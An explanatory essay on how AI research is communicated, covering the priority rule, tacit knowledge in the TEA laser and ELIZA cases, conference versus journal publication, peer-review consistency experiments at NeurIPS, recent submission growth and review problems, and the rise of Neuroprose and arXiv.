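# How AI research spreads through papers, preprints and released code

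## What a paper, a preprint, a code release and a set of weights each pass on

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers publish their results in writing and, increasingly, as files that a computer can run. The basic written form is the paper, which reports a research result in a journal, in the proceedings of a conference or on a preprint server, a public website where authors post their own manuscripts. Proceedings are the collected papers that a conference has accepted, in AI usually after full peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and advise whether to accept it. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. Organisations also issue technical reports about their own work without outside review. The files are code, meaning the programs the researchers wrote, and weights, the learned numbers in a trained model.

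AI researchers have circulated results in writing since the field began. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theory Machine, one of the earliest AI programs, in a 1956 memorandum of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. But someone can learn of a result without being able to check it, or use it without knowing whether the account of how it was produced is true. Papers, preprints, code releases and weights differ greatly in how well they help people learn of a result, check it and build on it.

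### What a reader can do with each

Readers of a paper can judge its claims by asking whether the experiment tests what the authors say it tests, whether they compared their method with a serious rival, and whether the numbers support the conclusion. Readers can also use the idea in their own work. But a paper alone gives them nothing to run, so to check the result themselves they have to write new code from the description and see whether they get the same result, which is called re-implementation.

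A preprint contains the same sort of text as a paper, so it is no more or less useful to someone who wants to run or change what it describes. By posting one, researchers can put a public date on a claim without waiting for reviewers, but readers then have to check the work themselves. A technical report can look just like a preprint, but the organisation publishing it alone decides what goes in, and no referee can ask for a missing table.

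What a reader can do with released code depends on whether it is training code, which produces a model from data, or inference code, which runs the finished model. With the training code, the data and enough computing power, she can try to reproduce the paper's results, that is, obtain them again using the authors' own materials. She can also change one line to see its effect, and look up small settings that papers often leave out, such as how far the model adjusts at each step or how the programmers cleaned the data. Without the data, she can read the training code but can't rerun it. Even with both, almost no one can afford the computing needed for the largest models.

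Reproduction and re-implementation test different things. If the original program contains a mistake that inflates the score, a faithful reproduction will give the same inflated score. A new program written by someone else probably won't share the mistake, so a successful re-implementation is better evidence that the result is real. It also shows that the description was good enough to work from. A failed re-implementation is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, the description may be incomplete, or the person who wrote the new program may have made a mistake.

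When a developer releases open weights, which anyone may download, a reader with inference code can run the model on her own questions and measure how well it does. She can also train it further on her own data or put it inside a product, so weights let her build on the work more than any paper does. However, the weights contain no readable record of the data or steps that produced them, so she can check the developers' claims about how well the model performs but not their explanations of why.

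### Why researchers give results away

A method that everyone can copy is hard to sell, but researchers publish anyway, largely because of the priority rule, which credits a discovery to whoever publishes it first. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1988), treats that credit as a peculiar kind of property, in which a scientist comes to own a result by giving it away. Colleagues who use the published work owe its author recognition, which takes the form of citations, prizes and, for a very few, a law or constant that bears their name. Money and jobs follow from that recognition. Merton traced the arrangement to Henry Oldenburg, the seventeenth-century editor of the Royal Society's *Transactions*, who persuaded habitually secretive researchers to disclose their discoveries by guaranteeing them the credit.

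Giving credit to whoever is first encourages openness, because researchers can't prove they were first without showing what they found, and colleagues can't credit work they have never seen. Delaying publication is risky because coming second earns little credit. Recognition is uncertain even for those who publish promptly. Merton cited a count of about nineteen million articles published in the physical and biological sciences between 1961 and 1980, in which 58 percent of the articles that were cited at all were cited only once.

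In *Toward a new economics of science*, the economists Dasgupta and David (1994) asked why a society would want to reward researchers for publishing first. According to AcaWiki's summary, they started from the observation that research is very hard for outsiders to monitor. A funder can't easily tell an idle researcher from an unlucky one, but it can see who published first, and a fixed salary supports those who didn't. Knowledge is also a public good, since one person's use of a theorem leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and markets are bad at supplying such goods. Dasgupta and David concluded that science and technology differ mainly in their reward systems. Scientists are rewarded for disclosing their results, while researchers in technology, or their employers, earn by owning results and keeping them secret. Companies that do research therefore have different incentives from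 universities, and Merton was already worried in 1988 that renewed secrecy, if it lasted, would change how science works.

Dasgupta and David also saw flaws in the priority rule. Who makes a discovery matters a great deal to researchers but hardly at all to society. The rule has another flaw for anyone who wants to use a result, because it rewards the claim to a discovery. An author needs to publish only enough to convince colleagues that she got there first, which may be much less than they would need to reproduce the result.

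### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970 after two years of military classification. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one could assemble the simpler version in a few days. Articles about the laser kept appearing, but Collins met nobody who had got one working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory where the laser worked, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers.

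Scientists left some information out of their articles on purpose. Collins judged that the early articles were priority claims and little else. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it, but never enough" for anyone else to repeat it. Scientists who received visitors used a gentler version of the same tactic, answering every question truthfully but volunteering nothing.

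The rest was missing because the authors didn't know it themselves. Know-how that practitioners have but their papers do not state is called tacit knowledge. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a second laboratory found the job impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins later described another problem in *Physics Today*'s *Q&A*. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long, and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a metal frame, but no diagram showed that this mattered.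 Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

Collins himself asked how far this generalises. He had picked a new, hands-on technique because it would display tacit knowledge clearly, and he called it untypical of science as a whole. He also did not claim that building from print was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to follow it, although it began by telephoning the authors. Collins (2001) described a much slower case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire until 1999, some twenty years after they were made, and he attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

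This should be less of a problem for software. A programmer who releases her program passes on a working copy that includes even the choices she didn't notice making, much like mailing the laser itself with its short lead attached. But for much of AI's history, programmers did not routinely release their programs.

### ELIZA, rebuilt and then recovered

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s and described it in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in 1966. The program held typed conversations by following rules that each paired a pattern with a template for the reply. A rule might look for "hi" followed by any other words, and answer "hello from" plus those words. The rules were in a separate file, called the script. The famous script, DOCTOR, made the program behave like a caricature of a psychotherapist who turns the patient's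 statements into questions. Weizenbaum's article included the whole DOCTOR script, with some misprints, but not the program that read it.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) traces how ELIZA spread. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the engineering firm BBN, read Weizenbaum's article on ELIZA and wrote a program that did the same in Lisp, which was fast becoming the standard language of AI. BBN went on to build the core of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's version spread across that network, which the computer running Weizenbaum's version never joined. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a version in BASIC by Jeff Shrager that was only a couple of pages long. Owners of the first home computers typed it in and created hundreds of variants.

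Lane and colleagues call Cosell's re-implementation a near-clone, so the article had conveyed the idea and the style of conversation well enough for a competent stranger to recreate them. The priority rule also worked, since people kept crediting Weizenbaum even as his own program dropped out of sight.

The losses were less visible. For some fifty years people in the field believed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp, because the printed script looked like Lisp. He had used MAD-SLIP, a combination of MIT's everyday programming language and a library of his own. The program's purpose was also lost. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and that its accidental spread led the public to see it as a chatbot. The program's teaching mode nearly vanished too. Weizenbaum had named ELIZA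 after the pupil in *Pygmalion* because a user could teach it, and his code had seven commands for adding, replacing and ranking rules in mid-conversation. His article mentioned this mode only once, briefly, so a programmer working from the text had practically nothing to copy.

This came to light because Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout of the code in a box of Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Getting it to run took three more years. Scanning software couldn't read the faded print, so members of the team typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand. They ran the code on an emulator of the IBM 7094, the 1960s computer that Weizenbaum had used, under a restored copy of its operating system. Some functions were missing. The team had no documentation for one of them, which sorts characters into categories, so they worked out its behaviour from the lines that called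 it. After they fixed the last problem, a single wrong character, the program held a conversation again on 21 December 2024.

Lane and colleagues then ran the recovered code with the 1966 script, after correcting the misprints, and typed in the patient's side of the published conversation. The replies matched the published ones except in two places. The sentence "He says I'm depressed much of the time" produced gibberish until they changed "I'm" to "I am", and a remark about the speaker's father drew the reply "= DIT". The recovered code does not support a kind of rule in the 1966 script that rewrites part of a sentence before answering it, which suggests that the printout is an earlier version than the one Weizenbaum wrote about.

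This is nearly a reproduction. The code is Weizenbaum's, and by the team's count 96 percent of what now runs is exactly what they found, but the version behind the published conversation is still missing. The team learned things from the old code that sixty years of re-implementations could not show, including the language it was written in, its teaching mode and a bug. If a user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", the program mistakes it for a memory address and crashes. Lane and colleagues think they would have had great difficulty finding this by reading the code. They left the bug in because fixing it would mean changing the core of Weizenbaum's program.

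## How AI came to publish in conference proceedings

### Memos, workshops and the first conferences

ELIZA became known through a journal, but in the 1960s the quickest way to follow an AI laboratory's work was to get on its mailing list. The AI group at MIT issued its work as numbered memos. John McCarthy wrote the first, a sketch of the programming language that became Lisp, in September 1958. He worked out the theory behind the language in Memo 8 the following March, and *Communications of the ACM* printed the finished paper in April 1960. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962, and the group he built there soon had its own numbered series.

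Memos suited a small field. Authors needed no referee and had no page limit, and the number and date on the cover recorded who had an idea and when, which mattered under the priority rule. Some memos became standard references long before any journal printed them. Gerald Sussman and Guy Steele introduced Scheme, an influential dialect of Lisp, in MIT's Memo 349 in December 1975, and no journal printed the memo until 1998. But researchers with no ties to the big laboratories might never hear of a memo, and nobody outside the laboratory had vetted it.

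Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who led AI research in Edinburgh, brought some of these scattered groups together. He held the first Machine Intelligence workshop in 1965, and the organisers published the talks in a series of hardback books that any library could buy. In the fourth volume, published in 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a program everything that an action leaves unchanged, such as the colour of the walls when a robot moves a box.

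The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) first met in 1969. *On the Evolution of A.I. and Machine Learning* (Audibert, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) counts 63 papers in that year's proceedings, including Cordell Green's on QA3, a program that could write other programs and solve practical problems for a simple robot. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* followed in 1970. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its first conference in 1980, and that year a smaller group met in Pittsburgh for what became the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data, got their own journal, *Machine Learning*, in 1986.

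The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since, began in 1987. It brought together people working on neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* lists 90 papers for the first year and 94 for the second. Neural-network researchers were soon also copying one another's manuscripts over the internet using FTP, a file-transfer method.

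### Why a conference paper counts as a full publication

In most sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss unfinished work and save the finished version for a journal. In computer science, the conference paper is often the final version. In October 2020 the computing bibliography dblp listed 4.9 million publications, and just over half were in conference proceedings. Electrical engineering, from which much of computing grew, relied more on journals. In a 2019 ranking of the field's publications, only four of the top 50 were conference proceedings, and two of those also counted as computer science.

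Bouma-Sims (2021), in *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, tried to explain the difference by interviewing eight computing professors and reading old proceedings. In the early 1950s there were few researchers and even fewer computers, so people had to travel to see a new machine or meet someone who understood it. Engineering societies and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) ran joint conferences for them. Authors submitted their papers beforehand, and the organisers of one early conference typeset the proceedings carefully because they wanted a record "of permanent value". By 1966 at the latest, referees were reading full papers before accepting them.

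Many of the speakers worked for companies such as IBM or for government laboratories. Bouma-Sims argues that they cared less than professors did about publishing in journals, so they may have made conferences a place for final publication before universities had many computer scientists. As the field grew, journals could not print enough papers, and proceedings published the rest. By the late 1980s a refereed conference paper reached about as many readers as a journal article, and researchers whose best work was already in proceedings had little reason to switch to journals. His title refers to this kind of path dependence, in which nobody gains by switching alone, as with driving on one side of the road.

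Jonathan Grudin, who studies how people use computers, had offered a different explanation. He thought word processing made the difference because it let computer scientists produce decent-looking proceedings cheaply before a meeting. Bouma-Sims found the idea appealing but noted that Grudin gave no historical evidence. The carefully typeset proceedings of the 1950s are evidence that word processing didn't start the habit, though it could still explain why conferences grew so much in the 1980s. Eight interviews aren't enough to determine how much each cause mattered.

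Publishing at conferences hurt computer scientists' careers because university promotion committees counted journal articles, and computer scientists had fewer of them than their colleagues in physics or chemistry. In the National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994), an expert committee warned that the "paper counters" on promotion committees would probably hold conference publication against a candidate. A substantial majority of the faculty who answered a survey for the report preferred conferences, mainly because they were faster.

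David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman turned that report into advice for universities in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a two-page memo that the Computing Research Association's board approved in August 1999. They began from the computer scientist Fred Brooks's remark that discovering a fact about nature is a contribution, however small, but anyone can create a new program, so its author has to show that it is better than what existed before. Experimental computer scientists do this by building something and measuring it. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman therefore asked committees to judge the software or chip as well as the papers, and to get letters from people who had used it.

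They based their case for conferences mostly on numbers from the 1994 report. A conference paper took about seven months to appear, against one to two years for a journal article. It received four or five reviews, against two or three, and its author could present it to an audience of peers. They conceded that conference papers were short and that writers had little time to polish them, and noted that theorists still tended to expand them into journal articles. But "in those dimensions that count most", they concluded, "conferences are superior".

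The comparison slightly overrates conferences because it covers the number of reviews but not what reviewers can do. A journal referee can ask for another experiment and check whether the author has done it. Conference reviewers work to a fixed date and mostly have to accept or reject the paper as submitted. The memo was also advocacy, written by computer scientists to help other computer scientists get tenure. It seems to have worked, or at least to have described what was already happening. Ten years later, computer scientists arguing about whether conferences deserved their status thought the memo had ended the earlier debate.

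### The resignations at *Machine Learning*

Journals still mattered in machine learning at the turn of the century, and *Machine Learning* was the most important. On 8 October 2001, Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, emailed researchers in the field a letter of resignation from forty members of its editorial board. The signers of the letter, reproduced in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001), included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Daphne Koller, Stuart Russell and Richard Sutton.

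The signatories wrote that fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily, a commercial publisher did the field a service by printing and shipping them. The internet had removed that need, but the journal's publisher, Kluwer Academic Publishers, still restricted access. A university paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and an individual paid $120, and none of the money went to authors. The signatories argued that authors, who gave their work away, should at least get the widest possible distribution in return, and that the subscription cut them off from a potentially much larger community of researchers around the world.

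The signatories also had an alternative in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which Leslie Kaelbling had founded in 2000. Its editors put every article on the web for free and kept control of the site, while MIT Press sold a printed edition. Authors kept their copyright and only had to credit JMLR as the place of first publication. The signatories pointed to a precedent from 1999, when the editors of a logic programming journal resigned to join a cheaper rival at Cambridge University Press.

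Robert Holte, the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, replied five days later that the complaint about access was out of date (Holte, 2001, *Machine Learning journal*). He said that Kluwer now let authors post their articles on their own websites at any time, and that it posted every accepted article for free until the printed version came out, roughly six months later. He argued that subscribers were paying for a bound archival copy, just like people who bought JMLR from MIT Press, and that $120 for some 1,350 pages was good value. He didn't hope that JMLR would fail, because he thought there was enough good research for two journals.

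Kluwer (2001) replied on 19 October with a more commercial argument. The company said *Machine Learning* had been the premier venue in its field for 15 years, citing its rejection rate of over 55 percent and its place among the twelve most cited computer science journals. It promised libraries over 15 percent more content in 2002 for a price rise of under 5 percent. It also said that revenue from established journals paid for launching new ones and that publishers' taxes helped to fund universities.

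Holte was right that the terms had improved, but by his own account the improvements came in the previous twelve months, after JMLR had started. Kluwer still took down its free copy when an article was printed, so readers without a subscription then depended on each author to have posted the paper and kept the page working. JMLR's readers could find every article in one place indefinitely. Neither reply disputed the $1,050 fee or answered the complaint that the authors had supplied the work for nothing.

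Most of the field followed the forty editors who had resigned from *Machine Learning* in support of JMLR. Schölkopf (2021), in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, recalls that JMLR quickly became the flagship journal. As one of its editors, he is not a neutral source, but submissions grew from about 30 a month in 2013 to well over 100 in 2021, and volunteers still ran the journal. *Machine Learning* also survived, as Holte had hoped. When Springer Nature announced another subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in 2018, thousands of researchers signed a pledge not to write, review or edit for it.

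JMLR also helped the conferences. Neil Lawrence launched a sister series, now called the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, to publish conference and workshop papers on the same free terms, and ICML publishes its papers there. Free access to proceedings removed one more reason to prefer journals.

### What conference review certifies

Authors submit by a fixed deadline, and the organisers assign each paper to several reviewers, usually researchers who submit papers themselves. The reviewers score the paper and write comments. Most large AI conferences hide the authors' names from them. The authors then write a reply, called a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper. A more senior researcher, the area chair, reads everything and recommends a decision to the programme chairs, who run the process.

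Reviewers can catch a weak comparison or a faulty proof, but they work mostly from the text and rarely run experiments, even when authors supply code. Acceptance means that a few competent people found a paper plausible, new and interesting enough to publish, but other researchers may not have reproduced its results.

Even that limited judgement depends a good deal on which few people make it. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NIPS, split their reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26 percent).

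The 26 percent disagreement rate can make the committees look more consistent than they were, because each rejected most of the papers. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 of the 166, and the other committee rejected half of those. If both had chosen the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64 and both accepted about 11. In fact, both accepted about 22, roughly twice as many.

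The 2021 programme chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23 percent, and again each rejected about half of what the other accepted. If the same held for a recent conference with more than 5,000 accepted papers, a second committee would have rejected over 2,500 of them. Submissions grew from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, but the committees became no less consistent, which is good evidence that growth had not ruined review by then.

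The 2021 chairs also found that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary. Many submissions are close in quality, and their scores differ by less than two reviewers typically disagree. This is a problem for hiring committees, which tend to treat a low acceptance rate as a sign of careful selection.

Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 papers seven years later and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from the reviewers' personal taste. They found no correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers, but when they traced the rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, since people also cite what is fashionable or easy to find. Still, the conclusion fits the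 earlier finding that the two committees agreed far more about rejections than about acceptances.

Resubmitting a rejected paper is sensible for an author because another committee may accept it. If a paper has an even chance at each conference, the chance that at least one of three committees accepts it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Each resubmission also requires researchers in the field to write another set of reviews.

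### Twenty thousand submissions at a time

The number of papers has grown much faster than anything in the 2014 and 2021 experiments. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 papers in 2021, by Audibert and colleagues' count, and 5,290 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). A peer-review forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025), quotes the organisers' email with that year's figures and lists those of earlier years. ICML received twice as many submissions in 2026 as in 2025 (ICML, 2026).

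| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2021 | 5,513 | 1,184 | 21.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25.4% |

ICLR is the International Conference on Learning Representations, and CVPR is the main American conference on computer vision. The CVPR figures come from the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). AAAI sent 22,977 papers to full review for its 2026 conference. Researchers resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, so these totals overlap and overstate the amount of new research. The 2025 ICML count leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review, which may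 somewhat exaggerate the increase to 2026.

An acceptance rate also depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reported a rate of 27.4 percent of all valid submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision, many presumably after seeing poor reviews, and the chairs rejected 779 on procedural grounds or for their content. The conference accepted 39 percent of the remaining 13,763 papers.

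ICLR needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers in 2026, about four each, and reviewing at that scale brought problems. The chairs suspected that some reviewers were having large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, write their reviews. They ran two automatic detectors over every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. They left the final judgement to people, since detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may reasonably use a model to tidy her prose.

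The chairs also found submissions that cited nonexistent papers. A program compared every reference with bibliographic databases and the web, but it raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged paper, and the chairs rejected those confirmed to contain invented references. Such references are among the easiest faults to check for, and fabricated numbers in a results table would be much harder to detect this way.

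During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviewing, and published the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and reviewers felt pressure to raise their scores. The conference chairs reset every score to its value before the rebuttals, froze the discussion and gave each paper to a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. They report that acceptances matched reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about decisions on average, but some authors might still have changed a reviewer's mind if the discussion had continued.

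### Proposals to change the system, and the case for keeping it

In 2009 Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, questioned in an editorial letter whether computer science should rely so heavily on conferences. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, went further that year and argued that the field should move its finished work to journals. He thought competition for conference slots pushed researchers to write quick, safe papers and made meetings a chore people attended in order to publish. Joseph Halpern and David Parkes later proposed that conferences spread new results quickly and journals certify them.

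Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, wanted to separate distribution from review. In his scheme, authors would post papers immediately, and independent groups would review whichever ones they chose. When he and Bengio started ICLR in 2013, they put part of that idea into practice by letting anyone read and comment on submissions during review. ICLR still publishes its reviews, including those of most rejected papers.

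Other reforms aim to let authors revise their papers without restarting the review process. Since 2021, language-processing researchers have been able to submit a paper to a shared pool, the ACL Rolling Review, revise it in response to reviews, and then submit the paper and its reviews to a conference. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, introduced a revise-and-resubmit stage in a year when submissions rose 21.3 percent to 985. These reforms restore the strongest feature of journal review, but they require reviewers to read some papers twice.

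In 2022, JMLR's editors addressed the problem by helping to launch *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that accepts papers all year round. Its reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. They do not rank papers by importance, which removes much of the guesswork that split the NeurIPS committees. NeurIPS (2026) announced that its 2026 conference has room for 88 journal papers, with 64 from *Transactions*, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. This gives journal authors a conference audience they would otherwise miss, but 88 is very few compared with the more than 5,000 papers at the previous year's conference.

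Su and Su note in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown far faster than the supply of good reviewers. ICML now has authors rank their own papers to get more information from existing reviews. Weijie Su had earlier worked out one way to use such a ranking. Suppose reviewers give average scores of 6, 4 and 5 to three papers that their author ranks first, second and third. The second paper scored lower than the third, contrary to her ranking, so the method replaces both scores with their average, 4.5, and leaves the 6 alone. More generally, it finds the scores that are consistent with her ranking and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the originals. Su proved that, under some assumptions about what authors want, an author does best by ranking her papers honestly. The method doesn't help authors who submit only one paper.

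For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave every main-track paper one clearly labelled AI review, and the system wrote all of them in less than a day. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated these reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. Opinions of a review are weaker evidence than a count of the errors it caught, but they are hard to dismiss when so many human reviewers are overloaded. For its 2027 conference, AAAI is adding one AI review to two human ones in the first phase. The AI review does not count towards the decision, and authors whose papers are rejected in that phase cannot reply.

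Organisers who defend the present system mostly cite the fixed conference schedule. After NeurIPS 2025, some authors complained that area chairs had raised new objections without letting them answer. The NeurIPS chairs replied that giving everyone a fair chance to answer would have added weeks and derailed planning for an event with a fixed date. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a less time-consuming remedy being tested for 2026, in which area chairs write a first summary before the authors respond.

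The 2025 chairs also thought that, on balance, their decisions met the standards of earlier years, and they noted that the acceptance rate had held steady. A steady rate is weak evidence, since a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions will do so whether their quality is rising or falling. The 2021 experiment supports the defenders better, though submissions have more than doubled since then.

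Speed is now a weaker reason to publish at conferences, because researchers can post a preprint on arXiv, a public server, the day they finish it. Conferences still certify papers and bring together people who know the subject, and employers still give credit for conference papers. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the Computing Research Association's current guidance, calls conferences the primary venue for computing research, "on par with or preferred to journals". It cites acceptance rates below 20 percent as an example of how competitive they are. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each accept about a quarter of submissions.

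## Preprints, from departmental servers to arXiv

### Neuroprose and the Connectionists list

Around 1990, Jordan Pollack of Ohio State University ran Neuroprose, a directory on one of the university's computers where neural-network researchers could post papers for anyone on the internet to download. They announced their papers by e-mail, mainly on Connectionists, a mailing list at Carnegie Mellon University.

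The 13 December 1990 issue of Neuron Digest, a bulletin for the same community, carried a typical announcement. Two brothers in Montreal, Yoshua and Samy Bengio, had written a technical report on neural networks that learn how to learn. Programmers normally fix the rule by which a network adjusts its connections. The brothers proposed making that rule a formula with adjustable numbers and training those too. Below the abstract, they listed the commands for getting the report.

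To get the paper, a reader connected to an Ohio State computer by FTP, logged in as "anonymous" with the password "neuron", and moved to the directory pub/neuroprose. She switched to binary mode so the transfer wouldn't garble the file, and typed "get bengio.learn.ps.Z". She then uncompressed the file on her own machine and printed it. The Bengio brothers also offered to mail a paper copy, but asked people to order one only if they couldn't use FTP.

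Other authors in the same issue distributed their reports differently. A group in Los Angeles required an e-mail request for each report, and the University of Texas charged five dollars, payable by bank cheque or money order. Steven Pinker and his colleagues at MIT put their study of children's grammatical errors on their own server. Martin Møller, of Aarhus in Denmark, used Neuroprose for a paper on a faster way to train neural networks. The journal *Neural Networks* printed that paper in 1993, more than two years after readers of the list could get it.

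The organisers of the Connectionists mailing list encouraged authors to post abstracts, as long as the report was online or the author would send out copies. They banned requests for reprints and required anyone looking for references to search a library first and share what they had found. In *Improving SNR on the list*, Wang presented these rules to another mailing list as an example.

Neuroprose grew quickly. Harris's *Bibliography of Technical Reports* listed 88 of its reports, none later than May 1991, and FUNET, the Finnish network that kept a full copy, later described the archive as "thousands of articles". But nobody checked the announcements. On 1 October 1996, *Ph.D. dissertation available* (Kremer, 1996) told the mailing list about a 138-page thesis, but its header line still had the placeholder "filename.ps.Z" instead of the file's name. It also spelled the directory "thesis"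 in the address and "Thesis" in the worked example, which a Unix computer treats as different directories. Anyone who copied the worked example would have got the thesis in about two minutes. Kremer also reserved the right to remove it at any time without notice.

Many departments ran servers too. Jordan (1995), in *Tech Report Available*, directed readers to MIT's server for AI Memo 1520, so by then anyone with FTP could download from the memo series that McCarthy had begun in 1958. Readers still had to know which server to try, and a paper could disappear when its author changed jobs or a department replaced a computer.

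### arXiv, and why computer scientists were slow to use it

Physicists solved that problem with a central server. Physics Today (2021) traces the server to Joanne Cohn, who e-mailed string-theory manuscripts to colleagues in the late 1980s while she was a postdoctoral researcher in Princeton. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, automated the exchange. Open Access Directory's *Timeline before 2000* dates the server's launch to 16 August 1991. Ginsparg's program accepted papers by e-mail, sent subscribers the new abstracts and returned the full text of any paper on request. The archive later took the name arXiv, and moved with Ginsparg to Cornell University in 2001.

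Computer scientists got their own section of arXiv in September 1998, when Joseph Halpern of Cornell and others set up the Computing Research Repository there with the support of the ACM. Most of them ignored it for years because they already had personal web pages. Researchers in some other fields were slow to use arXiv too. In April 1998, someone wrote to a mailing list for hearing researchers, in a message titled *Preprint archive*, to ask why more people didn't use it, since it was faster than going to the library and the print-outs were better than photocopies.

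In *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science* (2017), Charles Sutton and Linan Gong measured how common it had become to post computer science papers on arXiv. They searched arXiv for the papers that dblp listed for the field's most selective conferences, and found 23 percent of those from 2017, up from 1 percent ten years earlier. The share was above 60 percent in machine learning and theoretical computer science, but close to zero in some other areas.

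Of the papers from 2017 that were on arXiv, 56 percent had been posted before or during peer review. Multiplying that by the share of papers on arXiv gives about 13 percent of all the papers at those conferences that were public before review ended. Sutton and Gong counted only accepted papers, so their figures leave out preprints that conferences rejected or that nobody submitted.

For its first meeting, in 2013, ICLR had authors post their papers on arXiv and then submit them through OpenReview, a website that Andrew McCallum's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had built for public reviewing. The reviews stay online there, even for rejected papers. Researchers at Facebook posted RoBERTa, an improved way of training an existing language model, on arXiv in July 2019, and ICLR rejected it that December. Other researchers used the model heavily anyway, and the paper became one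 of the most cited in language processing.

In 2018 ICLR started hiding authors' names from reviewers. Since then, many of its submissions have been posted anonymously on OpenReview while also being available on arXiv under their authors' names during review.

### From posting to the final version

To post on arXiv today, an author registers, chooses a subject category and a licence, and uploads the paper, usually as source files that a program typesets. A newcomer to a category needs an endorsement, which is confirmation that they are a genuine participant in the field. Volunteer moderators, most of them working researchers, then check whether the submission is a scholarly contribution and in the right category, but they do not referee it. They can move, hold or refuse it. On most weekdays, a paper submitted by 2 p.m. New York time appears at 8 p.m. that evening.

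arXiv gives each paper a permanent number that begins with the year and month. Readers hear about new papers from arXiv's daily lists, social media or sites that collect them, and some write to the authors with corrections. Authors can post new versions, and arXiv keeps the old ones with their dates. Withdrawing a paper adds a notice to the record but doesn't erase earlier versions, which is a large change from Kremer's terms in 1996. Many authors submit the same paper to a conference, revise it after the reviews and replace the preprint with the accepted text.

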